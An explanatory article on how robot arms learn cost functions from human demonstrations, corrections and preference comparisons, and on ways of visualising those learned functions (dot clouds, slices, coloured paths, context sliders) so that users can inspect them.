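# Visualising learned cost functions so users can inspect what a robot has learned

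## What does a robot learn when it learns a cost function?

A robot arm that works near people usually has many ways to do the same job and needs a rule for choosing among them. In much of robotics that rule is a cost function, which gives every state of the robot and its surroundings a number, higher for states the robot should avoid. The arm then follows the movement with the lowest total. Engineers can write a cost function by hand, but a robot can also learn one from ordinary people, who show it a movement, push it when it goes wrong, or say which of two movements they prefer. The learned function is stored as numbers inside a program, which those people generally cannot read. Visualising the cost function means drawing its values over a view of the scene, for instance as colours, so that a user can see which places the robot will avoid and which it will pass through freely.

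A robot arm has to carry a cup of coffee, or on another occasion a knife, across a kitchen table with a stove, an open laptop and a person sitting at one side. The shortest path passes over the laptop. Much of the research uses some version of this table. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) built three versions in simulation, with the arm carrying a block, a cup or a utensil. The right behaviour is hard to program in advance. In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) argue that people want a robot to keep water away from electronics and knives away from bystanders, but that such preferences vary between users, tasks and rooms, so an engineer can hardly list them without knowing where the robot will work.

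### States, features and weights

A state describes the robot and the scene at one instant. For Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, it is a list of 23 numbers: three for the position of the end effector (the robot's hand or tool), nine for its orientation, nine for the positions of the laptop, the stove and the person, and two for circumstances such as the heat of the stove and the sharpness of the utensil. A trajectory is one complete movement, represented as a sequence of states. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) simulate a very similar table in *Asking Smarter Questions* and store each trajectory as 21 states.

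Nobody has preferences about 23 raw numbers, so the cost works through features. A feature is one measurable aspect of a state. The laptop feature in *Context Matters* is the horizontal distance from the end effector to the laptop, with a cap at 0.8, so that every position farther away counts the same. Another feature measures how a utensil points: 1 when it points straight at the person, −1 when it points directly away. Each feature has a weight, a number that says how much the feature counts. The simplest and commonest form of cost multiplies every feature by its weight and adds up the results, first within each state and then over all the states of the movement. Because the weights stay the same along the way, one can just as well total each feature over the movement and weigh the totals:

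C = w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂ + … + wₖΦₖ

Here Φ₁ is the total of the first feature along the trajectory, w₁ is its weight, and k is the number of features.

Suppose the cost has two features, laptop closeness and length. Laptop closeness is high when the cup is near the laptop, and length is the path's length divided by that of the straight route. Route A detours around the laptop, and route B goes nearly over it.

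| | Laptop closeness | Length | Cost with weights (2, 1) | Cost with weights (0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.45 |
| Route B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

The robot takes the detour when the laptop weight is 2 and the length weight is 1, but it carries the coffee over the laptop when the laptop weight is lowered to 0.5. The length weight, the table, the routes and the features stay the same. The robot switches routes when the laptop weight is 0.8 times the length weight. So when a robot with fixed features "learns a cost function", it learns the relative weights that determine such trade-offs.

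Many papers use a reward function instead, which is the same rule with the sign reversed, so that higher is better. Anyone looking at a picture of a learned function needs to know whether high values are good or bad. In the displays of Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, a high value marks a place where the robot respects the user's wish. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) plots a laptop-avoidance feature whose high values mark places to avoid.

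### From people's behaviour to weights

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formulated the problem in 2000. As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts, one of their reasons was that a reward often describes behaviour more compactly than a list of what to do in each state. A compact rule also carries over to new situations. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) give the example of a person who pulls a robot arm closer to one table, after which the arm also travels closer to a second table that the person never touched. This generalisation makes learning a cost attractive, but it is also why someone should inspect the result, since the robot applies a rule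 learned from a handful of movements to the whole room.

People can supply the evidence in several ways. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that most of these fit one pattern, in which the person picks from a set of options and is more likely to pick those with lower cost. Even switching the robot off fits, since the person could have let it carry on.

In a demonstration, the person guides the arm through the whole task, and the options are all the movements they could have shown. The usual assumption is that the probability of a movement is proportional to exp(−βC), where β expresses how reliably the person acts on their preferences. The learner then looks for weights that make the demonstrated movements probable compared with the alternatives. This goes wrong when the teacher has too much to attend to. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker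 and Bobu, 2026) describes someone who concentrates on holding the coffee upright and passes the laptop at a different distance each time. The demonstrations cannot show whether the person doesn't care about the distance to the laptop or was too busy with the cup to control it.

A physical correction is smaller: the robot is already moving, and the person pushes it onto a better path. Losey and colleagues compare the feature totals of the planned route with those of the route the push implies, and shift each weight in proportion to the difference. Written for costs, their rule is:

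new weight = old weight + α × (total on the planned route − total on the corrected route)

The constant α sets the size of the step. Suppose a robot with the weights (0.5, 1) sets off on route B and the user pushes it onto route A. With α = 1, the laptop weight rises by 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to 1.0, and the length weight falls by 0.4 to 0.6. Route A now costs 0.94 and route B costs 1.2, so the robot takes route A next time without help.

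But the length weight has dropped as well, and the user probably didn't mean that long routes are fine. Losey and colleagues tried a variant that changes only the weight of the feature that the push altered most. In the example, this gives weights of (1.0, 1), which still favour route A, at 1.5 against 1.6. In their study with twelve people, the variant produced fewer weight changes in the wrong direction. But when only one weight was wrong to begin with, the robot learned less accurately how high to carry the cup.

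A push is hard to interpret because it changes several things at once. Ngui and colleagues point out that dragging the arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. They simulated a table with a harmless cup next to the laptop and trained several models on movements of the arm away from the laptop. Every model learned to avoid the area where the laptop and cup had originally stood, rather than tying the cost to the laptop itself.

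The moment a person chooses to step in provides some extra information. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) turned each of 876 corrections by 120 people into a series of paired comparisons. Some compared the corrected path with the path it replaced, and others compared earlier and later moments leading up to the intervention. Learning from both kinds together worked well for inferring what the person was aiming for and for predicting corrections.

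A paired comparison is also something a robot can simply ask for. It shows two movements, or two states, and the person picks one. To learn from the answer, the robot needs a model of how people choose, and nearly everyone uses the rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For costs it reads:

P(A chosen over B) = exp(−C_A) / (exp(−C_A) + exp(−C_B))

The probability of choosing route A depends only on the difference between the two routes' costs. With the weights (2, 1), route A has a cost of 1.6 and route B has a cost of 2.2, so the probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6)), or about 0.65. Equal costs would give 0.5, and a much larger gap would bring the probability close to 1.

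The robot can use the same rule to infer weights from a person's answers. Suppose a robot considers only the two weight pairs in the table and starts out treating them as equally likely. A person picks route A with probability 0.65 under (2, 1) and 0.46 under (0.5, 1). If the person picks A, the probability of (2, 1) rises from 50 to about 58 per cent. One answer is weak evidence, so studies ask for dozens. Each answer is stronger evidence if the person chooses more consistently. As with demonstrations, this consistency can be represented by multiplying both costs by β. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues set β to 20 for their simulated users, which makes the choice of A almost certain when its cost is lower by 0.6. Their learning algorithm did not have this value and assumed β = 1.

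Comparisons are popular largely because they are easy to give. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues compared the workload ratings of twelve people who answered comparisons with those of twelve others who had guided a real arm by hand. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for the comparisons and 31.7 for the demonstrations. Overall workload was also lower for the comparisons, at 17.4 against 24.2, but with groups this small that difference could be due to chance.

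### Why the user cannot see the result

A cost with two named features and two weights is short enough to read at a glance, but "laptop 2, length 1" means little to someone who doesn't know the units. Many learned costs instead use a neural network, a function made of layers of simple units with an adjustable number on every connection. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues keep named features and a weighted sum, but they pass each feature through a small network that reshapes it according to context, meaning properties of the scene, such as the heat of the stove, that change how much the feature matters. The network has three layers of 32 units. Although tiny by current standards, it has roughly 2,900 adjustable numbers, none of which stands for the stove or the laptop. A user could read the weights in the sum and still not know what they multiply.

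Good behaviour doesn't show that a robot has learned the right cost function either, because many cost functions produce the same behaviour. In the example, every laptop weight above 0.8 sends the arm along route A. Weights of 1, 2 and 50 all give the same path on that trip, although a robot with a weight of 50 would make absurd detours elsewhere. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes.

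People who teach a robot can feel that it has understood them without seeing what it learned. In the first study by Losey and colleagues, ten participants worked with an arm that learned from their pushes and with one that merely yielded and then returned to its old plan. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning arm 5.1 for understanding what they wanted and the other arm 1.7. The learning arm did not score statistically significantly better on two questions about whether participants could anticipate its responses. One participant said that after a hard enough push it would "fall into another mode". The learning arm did perform better, so the participants' impression that it had understood them was correct in that experiment, but they formed it without seeing any of its weights.

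An inspection display is a screen or headset view on which a user directly examines the learned cost or one of its features. Its main purpose is to let the user compare what the robot has learned with what the user wants, including in places the robot has not yet been. Researchers cannot make this comparison themselves because they cannot observe a person's preferences, so Wang and Fitzgerald had to judge their learned functions indirectly, by how well these predicted people's goals and corrections. Users can at least try to compare the learned cost with their own preferences once it is visible.

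The obvious users are therefore the people who taught the robot, and Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested their display on them. Twelve participants, aged 22 to 65, first described what they wanted in a sentence or two. One wrote: "The sharper the utensil, the further it should be from the person." Each then answered 100 comparison questions about that feature and looked at a display of what the robot had learned, without having to read code or weights. They used the display only to judge how well each version of the learned feature matched their preference. Someone who shares the kitchen but never taught the robot would have as much reason to look, as would a technician deciding whether to retrain it, but the study included neither. Both would have to check the robot against someone else's preferences, which is harder than recognising their own.

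## How is a learned cost turned into a picture of the scene?

The twelve participants in that study saw a simulated kitchen table with a cloud of coloured dots above it. Each dot marked a place where the robot's hand could be, and its colour showed the value of the learned feature at that position. Most pictures of a robot arm's learned cost work this way. However, the learned function takes a whole state as its input, 23 numbers in this case, while a dot has only a position and a colour. The visualisation method has to supply the other numbers, and how it does so affects what the user sees.

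### From a hand position to a coloured dot

To make the picture, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues first pick random positions for the end effector, above the table and within the arm's reach. The laptop, stove and person stay where they are, and the program sets the context. Only the end effector's orientation remains, and the program needs a pose for the whole arm to determine it.

For each dot, the solver finds an arm pose by inverse kinematics, which calculates joint angles that put the hand at a given position. It accepts only poses in which the arm does not collide with anything. There are usually many such poses, because an arm with seven joints has seven angles to set and only three coordinates to match. It can hold its hand at one spot with the elbow up or out to the side, and with the wrist turned in many ways. The solver returns one of these poses, which determines the dot's colour.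 The choice makes no difference if the feature is the distance to the laptop, but if it is the angle of a cup, two neighbouring dots can have very different colours merely because the solver turned the wrist differently.

Once the state is complete, the program runs the learned function on it and gets a number. It repeats this for every dot and every setting of the context, so 8,000 dots and eight levels of stove heat take 64,000 evaluations. It then rescales the results so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

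rescaled value = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

Finally it draws the dots, lighter for higher values.

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) introduced FERL, a method that lets a person teach a robot a feature it lacks. The journal version, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), contains a simple example, in which the true laptop feature is 0.3 metres minus the horizontal distance from the hand to the laptop, or zero where that would be negative. When the hand is 10 cm from the laptop's centre, the value is 0.2, which rescales to 0.67. At 40 cm it is 0. The formula does not include height, so if the robot learns the feature correctly, the high values fill a vertical column above the laptop, 60 cm across.

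A picture like this shows one feature, not the total cost, and some parts of the cost cannot appear in it at all. In the example of the two coffee routes, one of the two features was path length, which a single hand position does not have. A cloud of dots for that robot could show only the cost of being near the laptop.

### What falls between the dots

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues used at most 8,000 dots because PyBullet, the physics simulator they drew the scene in, could not display more. For the user study, they cut the number to 5,000 to make the display faster. If the space above the table is one cubic metre, each of the 8,000 dots gets 125 cubic centimetres, so the dots are about 5 cm apart.

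The 8,000 dots are plenty for a broad feature. The column above the laptop contains about 2,260 of them if it is a metre tall. But if the robot has also learned to avoid a 6 cm wide ball of space around a candle flame, an average of only 0.9 dots will fall inside that ball. Because the dots are placed at random, there is a good chance that none will.

| Dots in one cubic metre | Average spacing | Chance that a 6 cm ball contains no dot |
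|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (user study) | 5.8 cm | 57% |
| 8,000 (figures in *Context Matters*) | 5.0 cm | 40% |
| 10,000 (FERL) | 4.6 cm | 32% |
| 64,000 | 2.5 cm | under 0.1% |

Halving the spacing takes eight times as many dots, and a spacing of 1 cm would take a million. Long before that, the dots in front would hide the ones behind. Turning the scene helps. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), participants watched a simulated robot, typed corrections, and could rotate, pan and zoom with a mouse. Even so, a dense cloud is hard to see into from any side.

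### Slices and averages

Another option is to draw a single flat slice through the space. In *Grasp-MPC*, Yamada, Murali and colleagues (2025) trained a network on more than two million simulated movements to judge how well a gripper is placed for picking up an object. Starting from a good grasp, they kept the gripper's orientation fixed and varied only its x and y coordinates. They plotted the learned value as both colour and height, which gives a surface with a valley around the good grasp.

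The landscape slopes because it shows a value function, which estimates the total cost still to come, with later steps counting slightly less. The underlying cost has only two levels: 0 at or near the end of a successful grasp and 1 everywhere else. States ten and fifty steps short of success both cost 1, but with the discount of 0.99 per step that Yamada and colleagues use, their values are about 9.6 and 39.5. A plot of the cost itself would be flat with a hole in it. Both are legitimate pictures of what a robot has learned, but a user who mistakes one for the other will misjudge how heavily the robot is penalised for being in a particular place.

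A slice needs only 10,000 dots to cover a square metre at 1 cm spacing, but it leaves out everything off the plane, and the wrong plane can hide a feature completely. FERL's table feature, for example, is the hand's height above the table. This is constant across a horizontal slice, so a perfectly learned table feature looks the same there as one the robot failed to learn.

Bobu and colleagues sampled 10,000 states from those the arm can reach and drew them as a three-dimensional cloud, coloured from blue for low values to yellow for high ones. They projected the cloud onto a plane instead of slicing the space, then divided the plane into a grid and gave each cell the average value of its states. They used the horizontal plane for the laptop and a vertical one for the table. Cells without states stayed white, which a viewer could easily mistake for a value.

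The states behind these pictures consisted of 27 numbers, the positions of all the robot's joints and of the objects. As long as the objects stay in place, the arm's seven joint angles determine all 27 numbers, so each cell in the two-dimensional picture averages over five independent ways of moving rather than 25, which is still enough to distort the picture.

If a cost is 0 when the cup is upright and 1 when it is tilted, and half of the sampled poses at every spot have a tilted cup, every cell averages 0.5 and the picture is one even colour. A network that has learned nothing about cups and outputs 0.5 for every state produces the same picture. The standard deviation within each cell would distinguish them, at 0.5 for the first and 0 for the second, but FERL's plots show only averages. Averaging can also hide the effect of height. If a robot has learned to avoid only the lowest 10 cm above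 a laptop, in a workspace a metre high, the cells over the laptop average 0.1. The user sees a faint patch, even though the robot gives a low pass over the laptop the highest possible cost.

Averaged pictures can still reveal faults. One FERL feature penalised being above either of two objects and, to a lesser extent, passing between them. The picture of the learned feature had roughly the right shape but lacked the finer structure of the true one. When Bobu and colleagues retrained the network on only the nine numbers that matter, the positions of the hand and the two objects, the missing structure appeared. They could spot the fault because they had written the true feature themselves and could compare the two pictures. The twelve people in their user study, who saw three-dimensional pictures of the features they had taught, also worked from definitions supplied by the researchers. Someone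 teaching a robot at home has no picture of the true feature to compare with the learned one.

### Colouring movements

A picture can show an entire reward function if the environment is small enough. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) used a grid of 10 by 10 squares on which an agent can stay put or move in four directions. They drew a circle in each square for staying and four triangles for leaving, so about 500 coloured shapes show the whole function. Mountain car, a standard test problem in which a weak-engined car has to get up a hill, has infinitely many possible steps, so they instead plotted the reward over time along the runs of an expert driver.

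A robot arm's learned reward can also be shown by colouring the path of its hand. Ngui, McBeth and colleagues (2024) did this in *Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration*, using RADER, a system in which a person wearing a headset teaches a virtual robot arm by dragging it. They repeated FERL's table, laptop and person scenarios with 20 movements per feature, once in the headset and once with a real arm. Their paper shows ten of the movements for each feature and method, coloured by the learned reward. It also plots each learned feature over all the places the arm can reach, next to the true feature.

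The plots over the whole reachable space showed that, for the feature about keeping clear of a person, both learned versions had a wider area of low reward than the formula. This would have been harder to see on the paths. Ngui and colleagues attribute the difference to the teacher, who wanted the robot to stay farther away than the formula required. The teachers were the researchers, so the study provides little evidence about how other people would read such plots. The plots were figures in the paper, and the teacher did not work with them. In the headset, the teacher saw a translucent column above the laptop, which the researchers had added as a guide to where to start a movement and which did not show what the robot had learned.

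A coloured path avoids several of the problems with clouds and averages because every position on it belongs to a pose that the arm actually took. No solver had to choose the pose, and no average mixes upright cups with tilted ones. A path also allows a simple check, because a movement that ends badly should end in a colour that indicates high cost. When Yamada and colleagues coloured movements towards good and bad grasps, the learned cost was higher at the end of the movements towards bad grasps.

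The weakness of colouring only the teaching movements is that they cover few positions. The movements in FERL averaged 39 states, so ten of them give 390 coloured positions, compared with 10,000 in the cloud. If the robot also learned from these movements, as in RADER, they show the function where the robot had the most evidence. Bobu and colleagues deliberately tested states that were often far from the teaching movements, because a learned feature is most likely to be wrong there.

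### Why rotations are hard to draw

A hand's position takes three numbers and its orientation takes three more, but a picture of the scene uses all three of its dimensions for position. The orientations do not fit on a separate flat drawing either. Turning a cup through 360 degrees brings it back to where it started, but moving in a straight line across a page never returns to the starting point. *TexFlow* (2026), which deals with crystal orientations in materials, notes that the space of rotations is curved and three-dimensional, so any two-dimensional picture of it loses information.

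One common approach is to make a separate picture for each axis. Murphy, Esteves and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit-PDF*, object that these pictures leave out how the axes combine, so they do not determine the whole distribution. Their program estimates an object's orientation from a photograph, and they devised a display of the resulting probabilities that keeps all three numbers describing an orientation. A dot's place on a sphere shows where one axis of the object points, its colour shows how far the object is turned about that axis, and its size shows the probability. They then flatten the sphere into an oval map.

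This works well when most rotations have almost no probability, because the map stays mostly empty. Murphy and colleagues could make out even 60 separate peaks. It is less suitable for a cost, which has a value for every rotation, so the dots would cover the map and each other. Colour, the obvious way to show the cost, is already used for something else.

Including rotations also increases the computation needed for sampling. The coarsest grid of rotations that Murphy and colleagues use has 72 points, roughly 60 degrees apart, and each refinement multiplies the number by eight, to 576 and then 4,608. Combining 72 rotations with 8,000 hand positions gives 576,000 dots. Using 4,608 rotations, about 15 degrees apart, gives nearly 37 million.

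In practice, researchers draw only the part of the rotation they think matters. For the feature about keeping a cup upright, Bobu and colleagues plotted the direction the cup points on a vertical plane, with upright at the top. This ignores how far the cup is turned about its own axis, which doesn't affect whether coffee spills. It also puts a cup leaning 60 degrees towards the viewer on the same spot as one leaning 60 degrees away. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues drew only features based on distance and suggested flat projections like FERL's for rotations. Another option is to fix the orientation, as Yamada and colleagues did. With one panel for upright cups and another for tilted ones, the cost that averaged to 0.5 everywhere would be 0 throughout the first panel and 1 throughout the second.

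### Reading the colours

A display needs a key that names the good end of its colour scale, because papers use colour inconsistently and users cannot be expected to guess what it means. Light dots are the good ones in the display of Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, but in FERL's feature pictures the light colour, yellow, marks places to avoid, such as the space above the laptop. Another figure in the FERL paper colours movements by reward, with yellow for low and blue for high, so yellow still marks what is bad but now stands for low numbers instead of high ones. Yamada and colleagues use green and red to separate good grasps from bad ones in one panel, and low values from high ones in the next.

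Rescaling each learned function to its own range makes one that runs from 0.50 to 0.52 look as varied as one that runs from 0 to 1. This is mostly harmless for a complete reward function. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* explains that rescaling and shifting a reward leaves the resulting behaviour unchanged, and therefore converts all rewards to a range from 0 to 1 before comparing them. (The scaling factor must be positive, and if the reward is a sum over states, shifting is safe only when all movements have the same number of states.) The range matters for a single feature because the feature is weighed against others. With a weight of 2, a feature that runs from 0.50 to 0.52 can change the cost of a state by at most 0.04, compared with 2 for a feature that runs from 0 to 1.

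Forsey-Smerek and colleagues largely avoid this mismatch because they also rescale each feature inside the model, using the range of the network's outputs during training, before weighting it. The colours then correspond to what the robot uses, but the user can no longer see how clearly their answers separated the states. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, raw outputs of 0.50 and 0.52 mean that the person would pick the better state 50.5 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for outputs of 0 and 1. After rescaling, both pairs have the same contrast.

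Stretching can also hide variation. If 7,999 dots have values between 0 and 1 and one dot has a value of 10, all the others fall in the bottom tenth of the colour scale.

Even on a sensible scale, two rewards that call for the same behaviour can look completely different. Jenner and Gleave started with a reward of 1 at a goal square and 0 everywhere else. They then changed the reward for each step from a state s to a state s′ by adding

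γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ assigns an arbitrary number to every state and γ is the discount per step. Along any run the added terms cancel, except for one that depends only on the starting point, so the best behaviour stays the same. The picture, however, changes from one coloured square to a confusing pattern across the whole grid. Jenner and Gleave's remedy is to search the equivalent rewards for the simplest one and draw that. It recovered something close to the original picture when they had added the clutter themselves. Rewards learned from comparisons still looked noisy afterwards, and in mountain car they concluded that the remaining noise was probably an accurate picture of errors in what the program had learned.

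The choice of scale matters most when a user compares several pictures of the same feature. Suppose the stove feature runs from 0 to 1 when the stove is hot and from 0.98 to 1.00 when it is cold. If each picture had its own scale, the cold stove would appear to need as much care as the hot one. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues use one scale for every context of a learned feature, so the dots around the cold stove are almost uniformly light.

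## How can the display show that a cost changes with context?

A robot can carry a spoon straight over a cold stove, but most people want it to keep its distance from a hot one. The robot could learn a separate cost function for each case, but the user would have to teach it twice, and it still wouldn't know what to do about a warm stove. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues observe that the user's preference for safety over efficiency is the same in both cases, and that heat changes only the importance of the distance to the stove. Their robot therefore learns the preference and the effect of context separately. This also makes the effect of context easier to show, because the display can present one feature in one scene at several levels of heat.

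The paper came out in June 2025 as *Context Matters*, but the *Schedule* for the March 2026 Human–Robot Interaction (HRI) conference in Edinburgh lists it as *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features*.

### Keeping the weight and reshaping the feature

An engineer still has to supply the base features, such as the horizontal distance from the robot's hand to the stove. For each base feature that depends on context, the robot learns a calibrated feature, which is a function of the base feature and the state:

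φ′(s) = f(φ(s), s)

Here s is the state, φ(s) is the value of the base feature in that state, and f is a small neural network. The network takes the base value and all 23 numbers of the state, two of which describe the context, and returns a single number. After rescaling, this number ranges from 0, where the robot doesn't respect the feature at all, to 1, where it fully respects it.

The reward is a weighted sum of the calibrated features, and the cost is the same sum with the sign reversed:

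R(s) = θ₁φ′₁(s) + θ₂φ′₂(s) + θ₃φ′₃(s)

The weights θ stay the same in every context, but the values of the calibrated features can change. Suppose the stove feature has a weight of 1. When the stove is off, the calibrated feature is 1 wherever the hand is, so it adds the same amount to every position and does not affect which one the robot prefers. When the stove is hot, the feature is 0 close to the stove and 1 far away, so a position close to the stove costs one unit more and the robot prefers to keep away.

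Preference and importance are less distinct than this suggests. How far the robot should stay from a hot stove is also a matter of preference, and the twelve people in the user study disagreed about it. Strictly speaking, only the weights stay fixed. But the split is useful if the effects of context recur from task to task, as Forsey-Smerek and colleagues argue they do. In all three of their simulated scenes, heat affects the stove feature in the same way, whether the robot is carrying a block, a cup or a utensil. Once a robot has learned this effect, it can reuse it and learn only the weights for each new task.

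### Asking about one feature at a time

In an ordinary comparison, a person chooses which of two states they prefer overall. Suppose the hand is far from a warm stove but right above the laptop in one state, and clear of the laptop but closer to the stove in the other. The choice depends on how much the person cares about each object and how much difference the warmth makes, and a single choice cannot separate these influences.

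A contextual feature query also shows two states, but it asks about only one named feature. For the stove, participants chose the state in which the robot would "better respect the feature of stove distance given its context", or answered "States are equal". They could view each state from different angles and switch between the two. The program gave objects such as utensils different colours so that people would notice the context quickly. According to the instructions, 100 queries would take an estimated 8 to 10 minutes, or about five or six seconds each.

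The program draws the two states at random, so they usually differ in context as well as in position. A person might have to compare a light block the robot holds high up with a heavy one at medium height. Such questions can be hard to answer, but the display depends on them. If both states in every pair had the same stove heat, the answers would only rank the positions within each level of heat. Adding any constant to all the values for the hot stove would then contradict none of the answers, so comparing the colours in the hot picture with those in the cold one would be meaningless.

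The network learns from the answers through the Bradley–Terry rule, which here uses the values of a single feature instead of total costs. Suppose the network gives 0.8 to the first state and 0.2 to the second. The rule then predicts a 0.65 probability that the person will choose the first. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the actual answer. It is 0.44 if the person chooses the first state and 1.04 if they choose the second. Training adjusts the network to minimise the total loss over all answers.

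An "equal" answer counts as half a choice for each state, so the loss in this example is the average of the two, 0.74. If the network had given both states the same value, the loss would have been 0.69, the lowest possible for an "equal" answer. A fairly serious mistake therefore adds less than 0.05 to the loss, and training does little to correct it. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues multiply the loss on "equal" answers by ten, which raises the difference to about 0.44. They also add a very small penalty on large outputs. Without this penalty, a network that already ranks the states correctly could keep reducing its loss by moving the values further apart.

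"Equal" answers are the most direct evidence that a feature doesn't matter in some context. If a person says hovering over a cold stove is as good as staying a metre away, the network should give both positions the same value, and the display will then draw them in the same colour.

Once the calibrated features are ready, the program freezes them and learns the weights from ordinary preference comparisons. "Equal" answers were unhelpful at this stage, so the program skips them and asks another question.

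### Three pictures of a block

The simulated users make it possible to work out exactly what a correct display should look like, because Forsey-Smerek and colleagues wrote down a formula for each calibrated feature. One formula says that the heavier a block is, the closer to the table the robot should carry it:

value = min(1.8(d − 1)² + 1.5(w − 1)², 1)

The height of the hand above the table is d and the weight of the block is w, both on a scale from 0 to 1. (This w is a physical weight, not one of the weights in the reward.) For example, with a half-weight block at medium height, the two terms are 1.8 × 0.25 = 0.45 and 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, so the value is 0.825.

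| | Lowest position (d = 0) | Medium height (d = 0.5) | Highest position (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No block (w = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half weight (w = 0.5) | 1 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| Full weight (w = 1) | 1 | 0.45 | 0 |

The feature depends only on height, so all the dots at one height have the same colour. The cloud looks like a stack of flat layers, lighter where the value is higher.

With no block, every dot is as light as the scale allows, so the user can see that height doesn't matter. With the half-weight block, the dots are equally light up to about two fifths of the full height, then gradually darken, reaching only a moderate shade in the top layer. With the heaviest block, only the bottom quarter of the cloud is fully light, and the dots at the top are as dark as the scale allows.

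Between the second and third pictures, the dark part of the cloud gets darker and reaches further down. Multiplying the feature by a number for each block weight could not produce this change, because the shortfall from a perfect value of 1 grows by different factors at different heights. It roughly triples at medium height, from 0.175 to 0.55, but grows by a factor of only 1.6 at the top, from 0.625 to 1. So "importance" doesn't quite cover what the network learns, which includes what height counts as low enough as well as how much height matters.

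The user can see these differences only because the three pictures share one colour scale. If the picture for the half-weight block had its own scale, it would look almost the same as the one for the heaviest block, with dots running from fully light at the bottom to fully dark at the top.

### Moving the slider

In the user study, a person changed the context by dragging a slider. When the slider moves, the program keeps each dot's position and the arm pose it found for that dot. It changes one number in the state, such as the stove heat, then runs the network again and recolours the dots. If a dot gets darker, the change in context must be the cause. If the program picked new random positions or arm poses each time, the user could mistake the effect of a different wrist angle for an effect of the heat.

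The slider in Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' study moved in steps, snapping to the nearest of four settings spread over the range. For their pictures, they divided stove heat into 8 evenly spaced levels, block weight into 16, cup fullness into 6 and utensil sharpness into 4. All other contextual elements stayed at zero while the slider moved, so the user never saw, for instance, a heavy block next to a hot stove.

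Four settings are enough for the block, whose pictures change gradually. The stove is harder. The formula for the simulated user's stove feature is

value = (r + 1)² + 2(h − 1)² − 3, limited to the range from 0 to 1

where r is the hand's distance from the stove and h is the heat, again from 0 to 1. The formula applies only when the stove is on. When it is off, the value is 1 everywhere. At full heat, the robot has to be at the greatest distance, r = 1, to respect the feature fully. At half heat the distance is 0.87, and at a third of full heat it is 0.76. Even when the stove is barely warm, it is 0.41. Much of the change therefore happens at the moment someone turns the stove on. A user whose slider jumps from off to a third of full heat sees the pictures on either side of this change, but cannot tell whether the robot starts keeping its distance immediately or only as the stove heats up.

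The slider also shows just one feature at a time. When a robot with a heavy block is near a hot stove, the picture of the height feature has light dots just above the stove because the hand is low there, but the robot may still avoid that spot because of the heat. The picture also leaves out the feature's weight in the reward. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues gave their simulated users weights of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A robot with a weight of 0 for height ignores the feature, and one with a weight of −1 prefers the dark positions, but the display looks the same for both. A user who sees a light dot therefore knows that the robot considers the feature well respected there, but not whether the robot will go there.

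The display could instead show the weighted sum, using the same dots and a slider for each contextual element. That would be closer to what the robot acts on, but a dark dot could then come from the stove, the laptop or the height, and the user would have to work out which. The picture would also be harder to compare with a stated preference, since people tend to talk about one feature at a time, as in "stay further away when the stove is hotter".

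### Do separately learned features help the robot?

A display of calibrated features would be of little use if the robot learned worse costs with them than without. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested whether it did, using simulated users in three scenes. Each scene had three features and two contextual elements. One element was the heat of the stove, and the other was the weight of a block, the fullness of a cup or the sharpness of a utensil.

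They compared their method with networks that learn one shared internal representation from 10, 25 or 50 tasks, each with its own reward function. Another baseline trained on a single reward function. These networks have to learn the effects of context implicitly, from overall preferences. Each method first got 100 training queries when context affected one feature and 300 when it affected all three. The simulated users then taught ten reward functions that the shared networks had not trained on, and the methods had to learn these from a handful of preference comparisons.

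The score is the percentage of new pairs of states that the learned reward orders correctly, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The results are averages over six runs with different random starting points.

| Scene and features that context affects | Calibrated, 5 queries | Best multi-task baseline, 5 queries | Calibrated, 10 queries | Best multi-task baseline, 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
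| Block: stove distance only | 80.2% | 65.3% | 84.1% | 69.8% |
| Block: all three | 80.8% | 74.2% | 84.8% | 77.3% |
| Cup: stove distance only | 74.7% | 65.3% | 81.3% | 69.2% |
| Cup: all three | 80.7% | 71.4% | 82.4% | 72.6% |
| Utensil: distance to person only | 82.7% | 69.1% | 85.3% | 76.2% |
| Utensil: all three | 79.3% | 75.4% | 82.3% | 77.5% |

Calibrated features performed best in every case. The largest gap was 14.9 percentage points, for the stove feature in the block scene, and the smallest was 3.9 points, for the utensil scene with all three features. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues point out that with 100 training queries, a network trained on 25 tasks gets only four queries per task, and one trained on 50 gets two. With 300 queries, the shared networks get more queries per task, and the gap narrows.

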